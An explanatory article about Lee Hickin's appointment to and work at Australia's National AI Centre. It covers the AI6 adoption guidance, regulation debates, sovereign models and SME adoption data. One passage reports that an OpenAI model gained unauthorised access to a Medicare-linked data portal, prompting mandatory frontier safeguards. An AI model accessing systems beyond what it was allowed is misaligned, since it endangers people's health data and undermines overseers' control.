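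Hickin replied that they had "long been an advocate for the positive potential for AI". They also mentioned their work on responsible AI practices and said they were confident that Australia had "a strong AI powered economy ahead of it".

While at Microsoft, Hickin had already worked with the National AI Centre on an AI safety standard, Startup Daily reported. This was probably the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024, which Hickin would have to help industry put into practice as the centre's head.

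Hickin's exact start date at the National AI Centre is unclear. Startup Daily wrote on 17 March that Hickin had left Microsoft, while Information Age wrote a day later that Hickin "will resign". Microsoft confirmed to iTnews that Hickin was leaving for a full-time position at the centre.

Hickin's title has since changed from director to executive director, again on an unknown date. This may not have been a promotion, since the centre's titles were never very consistent. Press reports called Solar both director and general manager.

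iTnews, Startup Daily and Information Age quoted nobody who objected to the appointment. Information Age called Hickin "a safe pick" because they had both sold AI and audited it. It came closest to criticism when it brought up Hickin's overlapping roles at Microsoft and on the New South Wales committee.

The new job carried a similar potential conflict of interest. The centre advises businesses that may buy AI from Microsoft, and both of its directors had come from that company. None of the three outlets reported how the department would handle decisions affecting Hickin's former employer.

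### Voluntary standard or mandatory guardrails

Hickin joined the centre while the government was deciding how far to regulate AI. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard was guidance that companies could legally ignore, but the government had also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Under such rules, a company using AI to screen job applicants could face legal consequences for skipping a required safeguard.

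Information Age reported that regulators and civil society groups wanted legislation. They worried about privacy and whether people would get a fair process when AI affected decisions about them. They looked to the European Union, which had passed an AI law. Technology vendors lobbied against mandatory guardrails, arguing they would stifle innovation. The Business Council of Australia wanted the government to follow the United States and avoid rules that could hold back productivity gains from AI.

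Hickin was due to help industry apply the voluntary standard alongside the department's AI Expert Group, and to advise on implementing safeguards. Information Age asked whether Hickin supported the government's proposal, but Hickin declined to comment.

The 2024 slides also leave the question open. Notification and licensing would be binding, but they apply to the most capable models, whereas the Australian proposal concerned high-risk uses. A small model that screens job applicants would fall far below any computing threshold but could still do serious harm. Microsoft's sensitive-uses review is a closer parallel, because it too depends on what a system could do to people. But a company can believe in reviewing its own products and either support or oppose a law that requires it to.

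## What has Hickin done and argued as head of the National AI Centre?

Hickin took the job because they thought the centre "was focused on risks and rules, but wasn't focused on opportunity and potential", as they put it in a May 2026 interview with Place. They also thought it wasn't really talking to Australians about AI. Hickin wanted to keep the warnings but put them in proportion, and to tell organisations what they could gain by managing risks well.

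That's a bit unfair to the previous management, which had also run a competition for AI start-ups. But the centre's main advice to business was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of ten guardrails, and Hickin replaced it within months of arriving.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

The centre published the replacement on 21 October 2025, after consulting industry. According to the law firm Maddocks, it was meant to address a gap found by the 2025 Responsible AI Index. In that survey, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. Most organisations evidently needed help getting started rather than more persuading that AI should be fair and safe.

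The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) reduces the ten guardrails to six practices, which Hickin calls the AI6:

1. Decide who is accountable. Somebody answers for each AI system, including when it fails.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. The organisation works out whom the system could affect and how to treat them fairly.
3. Measure and manage risks. It looks for the particular ways AI can go wrong and decides what to do about each.
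4. Share essential information. People can find out where the organisation uses AI and get an explanation they can follow.
5. Test and monitor. Staff check the system before they rely on it, and keep checking.
6. Maintain human control. A person can step in and overrule the system.

The fourth practice covers two guardrails from the old standard, one on informing users and one on sharing information with other organisations in the supply chain. The centre also cut repeated wording and widened the audience from organisations that use AI to include those that develop it. Both documents were voluntary, so the shorter one removed no legal duty.

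The guidance has a short version, called Foundations, and a longer one on implementation. The non-profit Gradient Institute developed Foundations and its templates with the centre, according to the institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The institute's head, Bill Simpson-Young, had served with Hickin on the New South Wales AI committee. The templates include an AI policy, an example risk assessment and a register of the AI systems an organisation uses. In *Australia's AI moment*, Pedersen sees the guidance and templates as a first step towards ISO/IEC 42001, a more demanding international standard for managing AI.

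Hickin said at the Brisbane launch that the practices would give leaders clarity, as The Qldr's *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025) reports. Legal experts and academics said businesses and consumers also needed certainty about the government's approach and protection from potential harms.

### ai.gov.au

The centre's website, ai.gov.au, opened on 7 May 2026. In *A new front door for AI in Australia*, Hickin (2026) wrote that the site was meant to help Australians manage AI's risks and become skilled at using it, and to turn a confusing and often conflicting set of voices into usable tools and guidance.

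Hickin told Place that people had been going to social media, vendors' websites and intermediaries with something to sell. The complaint is fair, though odd coming from someone who spent about 18 years at Microsoft. A vendor can explain how its chatbot works but has little reason to tell a customer that a spreadsheet would be enough.

The site is also for charities, social enterprises and First Nations businesses. Hickin thinks not-for-profits may be bolder with AI than companies, because their staff worry less about losing their jobs than about "letting somebody down". That worry could also make a charity careful, since the people it helps may have the most to lose from a wrong answer about housing or benefits.

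The centre does much of its other work through partners. In August 2026 it held a two-day skills forum with the Future Skills Organisation, where Hickin called AI adoption "a team sport". Goswami (2026) reports in *'AI capability is a team sport'* that more than 250 people attended, and that updating a qualification takes 18 to 24 months. A course updated that slowly may teach tools that students no longer use when they enrol.

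### The National AI Plan and mandatory rules

The government's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, has three goals: capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The National AI Centre says it plays a key role in delivering the plan, and most of its work falls under the second goal.

A new body, the AI Safety Institute, does more of the work on AI risks. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave it the job of evaluating what new AI systems can do, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. For example, if a new model were good at breaking into computer networks, the institute would assess the danger, and Hickin's centre might then tell small businesses what to change. The centre is also due to work with the institute to educate Australians about risk.

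The plan also temporarily settled the argument over mandatory guardrails. The government did not go ahead with the general set it had proposed in 2024 for high-risk uses. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* instead promises protections that are "proportionate, targeted and responsive", with new laws where needed. This wording is very close to Hickin's, though there is no evidence that Hickin influenced the decision.

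The government then became more willing to legislate. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards on matters such as data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creatives. A new Office of AI in his department will draft the standards, and legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that the office will bring together AI work from across government. Hickin's centre therefore isn't the coordinator of national AI policy, despite its name.

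On 10 November 2026 Albanese went further and announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the main duties:

- Companies must let independent evaluators examine their models.
- They must maintain security controls throughout development and deployment.
- They must quickly notify the government of incidents.

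A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The announcement came after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White identifies the portal as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

These rules, like the proposals Hickin presented for Microsoft in 2024, target the most advanced models rather than high-risk uses. A company that screens job applicants with AI still has only voluntary guidance and existing general laws to follow.

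Some other rules may apply to ordinary uses of AI. Fraser (2026) describes ministers' safety priorities from July 2026, which include AI at work, a second round of privacy reform and "surveillance pricing", where a seller uses data about a customer to decide what to charge them.

### A farmer's safeguards

Since 2025, Hickin has mainly argued that safeguards should fit how AI is used. Hickin gave Place the example of a farmer who uses AI to work out how much feed and water the farm needs and to roster backpackers through the season. Hickin said such a farmer doesn't face an existential risk of harming people, and a leak of the farm's data won't cause a national security incident.

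The table below shows how that farmer might apply the AI6. The example is invented and does not come from Hickin or the centre. It assumes the farm has 500 cattle that each drink 50 litres a day.

| Practice | Feed and water forecast | Staff roster |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | The farmer signs off each order | The farmer answers for every shift and every pay error |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | A forecast 20% too low leaves the herd 5,000 litres short each day | Workers could lose pay or rest, and some may be afraid to complain |
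| Measure and manage risks | Keep several days of spare water | Set a maximum shift length, and keep passport and bank details out of the tool |
| Share essential information | Tell whoever feeds the cattle that the figures are estimates | Tell workers that software drafts the roster, and whom to see about a mistake |
| Test and monitor | Compare the forecast with the tank level every few days | Check each fortnight whether some workers keep getting the worst shifts |
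| Maintain human control | Read the tank and order by hand if the figures look wrong | Approve each roster before it goes out |

Hickin's argument works well for the farmer in the first column, who can see the tank, has spare water that leaves time to correct an error, and doesn't need an ethics committee. If the centre told that farmer to produce the same paperwork as a hospital, the farmer would probably ignore the guidance or give up on AI.

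A roster needs more care than the water forecast, even though the same farmer runs both on the same laptop, because it decides who works, when and for how much money, and many backpackers depend on farm work to extend their visas. Proportionality therefore makes sense when the farmer applies it to each use, but it could mislead if a small business concludes that it must be low-risk because it is small. The longer version of the National AI Centre's guidance covers both points, with one section on a proportionate approach to harm and another on the characteristics of AI that amplify risk.

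Hickin's argument is weakest on harms that are small at each organisation but large in total. If 2,000 small employers used the same recruitment tool, and it wrongly rejected one older applicant a year at each of them, no employer would notice a pattern, but 2,000 people a year would miss out on a job. The developer could spot the problem if it collected results from all its customers, so the centre had good reason to extend its guidance to developers, though they are free to ignore it.

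Complaints can also reveal such a pattern, but small businesses seem to be poor at collecting them. Saadeldin (2026) reports in *AI adoption insights* that about half of the small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) using AI check its output before it affects customers. Far fewer tell customers about the AI or give them a formal way to raise a concern.

Hickin also told Place that "there's probably a bigger risk in not embracing the opportunity" than in using AI. That may be true for the water forecast, but it is unproven as a general rule because the risk depends on what the tool does and whom its mistakes harm. When an employer saves time by automating recruitment, an error harms the rejected applicant.

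### Existential risk, bias and First Nations data

In the same interview, Hickin contrasted the existential risk of AI "globally wiping out humanity" with "more visceral but probably more real concerns" about bias and harm to disadvantaged communities. They also worried that AI could dismiss a culture or flatten it through Americanisation. Place reports that Hickin accepts AI has risks but thinks people can overstate them.

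The farmer example doesn't help much with existential risk. People who worry about that risk mostly fear what advanced models might do, or what someone might do with them, and a farmer's harmless use of a model gives no information about either. The Medicare incident, in the month after the interview appeared, was nowhere near a threat to humanity, but it showed that a frontier model can cause trouble that no user's safeguards would prevent. Hickin's advice to farmers can be right even if the developers of their tools need strict rules.

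Hickin said that data sovereignty for First Nations organisations still needed to be resolved. Data sovereignty means that a community controls how others collect and use information about it. For instance, a health service might put records about an Aboriginal community into an AI tool run by an overseas company. Removing names would protect individual patients, but the community might still object to how the company used the data or what it concluded about them. Hickin didn't propose a solution, and the AI6 don't specify who should have the final say.

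### Applied AI or Australian models?

Hickin's other main argument is that Australia should favour applying AI in industries where it has data and knowledge "unique to us" over building rivals to the models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Hickin made this argument in SmartCompany's *Lee Hickin on Why Australia's AI Edge Isn't What You Think* (24 March 2026), and named agriculture, biochemistry and medicine, and mining as such industries.

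The piece appeared in Neural Notes, a weekly column by Tegan Jones. *Australia's AI edge is data, not models, says National AI Centre*, a summary on another site, ontargetish, wrongly described Neural Notes as an AI company and Hickin as one of its executives.

The case for specialising rests on cost and data. Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, says world-leading foundation models require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Australia can't easily match that, but a mining company may have decades of geological surveys that no AI developer has seen. A general model could help its geologists search those records for promising places to drill, and the company could sell what it learns to mines in other countries. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* makes a similar case, arguing that value is spreading both to energy and computing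 infrastructure and to industry-specific products.

Jones warned that foreign companies may end up with much of the money. If the mining company's new product depends on one American model, the supplier can raise its price or change its terms. The danger is smaller if the company can switch easily between several models. Jones also pointed out that large incumbents often hold the best data, so a start-up with a good idea may have no data to work with.

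Others want Australia to have its own models. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that local companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October that the government should build domestic capability from the ground up rather than rely solely on American companies training models in Australia. They also wanted the government to buy from local firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. In January 2025, a computer science professor from Adelaide had argued in Firstlinks that language models were now critical infrastructure and that Australia needed AI reflecting its own culture, data and values.

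Hickin's worry about Americanisation is a decent argument for that side, because a tool built on an American model keeps some of that model's assumptions, however much Australian farm data it uses.

The two positions are partly compatible. Pedersen names two Australian language models, Matilda and Australis, and suggests that smaller, specialised models could reduce the need for enormous computing power. The disagreement is mostly over whether to spend public money on models and computers or on helping industries use what already exists. The federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence partly supported the first option in November 2026. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the committee recommended reserving computing capacity for domestic use and setting conditions on companies that train advanced models in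 Australia.

### How many small businesses use AI?

Three sets of figures describe SMEs' progress with AI. The first comes from the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey that the centre commissions from the research firm Fifth Quadrant. The second comes from an October 2026 report by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, which Bacudo (2026) describes in *AI adoption could add AUD $93 billion, report finds*. The third comes from National Australia Bank (NAB). Hickin (2026) presented it in *Building AI capability through collaboration*, when he announced that the bank and the centre would run education sessions together.

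| Source | Who and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SME AI Pulse (Saadeldin) | At least 400 owners and decision-makers a month, weighted by industry, state and business size | 43% reported some level of AI adoption from December 2025 to February 2026 |
| Tech Council (Bacudo) | Data from the software companies Deputy and Xero, and from LinkedIn | One in four use AI, and 5% use it broadly |
| NAB (Hickin) | The bank's research on SMEs | Workforce readiness of 3.8 out of 10; one in five users report transformational improvements |

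AI use is unlikely to have dropped from 43% to 25% in eight months, so the first two figures probably differ because they were produced in different ways. The Pulse counts any level of adoption, including limited, one-off use. It could include a café owner who once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement, while business software records might not. This is partly a guess, because Bacudo doesn't explain how the Tech Council defined a user.

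Employment Hero, Google and Deputy, which supported the Tech Council's report, also have an interest in the subject because they sell software to businesses. That is a reason for caution about the report's headline estimate that wider adoption could add up to A$93 billion a year. It is less of a concern for the adoption figure, which is the lowest of those available.

NAB's 3.8 is a workforce readiness score and can't be converted into a share of businesses. The one-in-five figure covers only SMEs that already use AI. If 43% of SMEs use AI, as the Pulse reports, fewer than 9% of all SMEs would have seen a transformation, though combining two surveys this way gives only a rough estimate.

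None of the figures measures what the centre has achieved. The Pulse recorded 45% in the three months to November 2025, when the new guidance came out, and 43% in the three months after. The drop doesn't show that the guidance put people off, because chance alone could easily produce a two-point change even if each quarter's 1,200 or so responses were a perfect random sample. The rise to 44% in February, which Saadeldin describes as a rebound, is also too small to show much, and that survey came before ai.gov.au opened.

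A later rise wouldn't prove much either, since businesses may adopt AI because it has become cheaper or their accounting software now includes it. To measure its own effect, the centre could offer help to a random half of the businesses that ask for it, make the other half wait six months, and compare the two groups. It could also count how many follow the AI6, since attendees at the August forum heard that using AI doesn't mean using it well.

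The Pulse is more useful for deciding what to do next. Among SMEs that don't use AI, about 65% distrust its decisions or strongly prefer human control, 54% consider it irrelevant to their business, and 19% don't know how to use it. The AI6 might help with trust, but they do little for farmers who see no use for AI. Fewer than 30% of agricultural businesses have adopted it. Hickin's feed-and-water example may do more for those farmers than a risk template would.

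### The November 2026 parliamentary report

The joint select committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* highlights two for small business. One is for the government to work with unions and industry so that organisations and workers both gain from AI, especially in SMEs. The other is for programmes and awareness campaigns that explain how AI could help a business.

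The centre already does much of this, so the most likely change is more of the same work. But Dynamic Business does not name an agency for the job, and the government could give it to another body. The committee also backed an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had announced two weeks earlier. With a separate regulator, Hickin's centre would continue to advise businesses without the power to penalise them.

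The recommendation on workplaces could change the advice. The committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them, and it wants employers to consult workers before a tool goes live. On the imaginary farm, the backpackers would have a say in the rostering software before the farmer started using it. None of the recommendations is law yet. Hickin, who was still executive director in late August 2026, may have to turn some of them into guidance.
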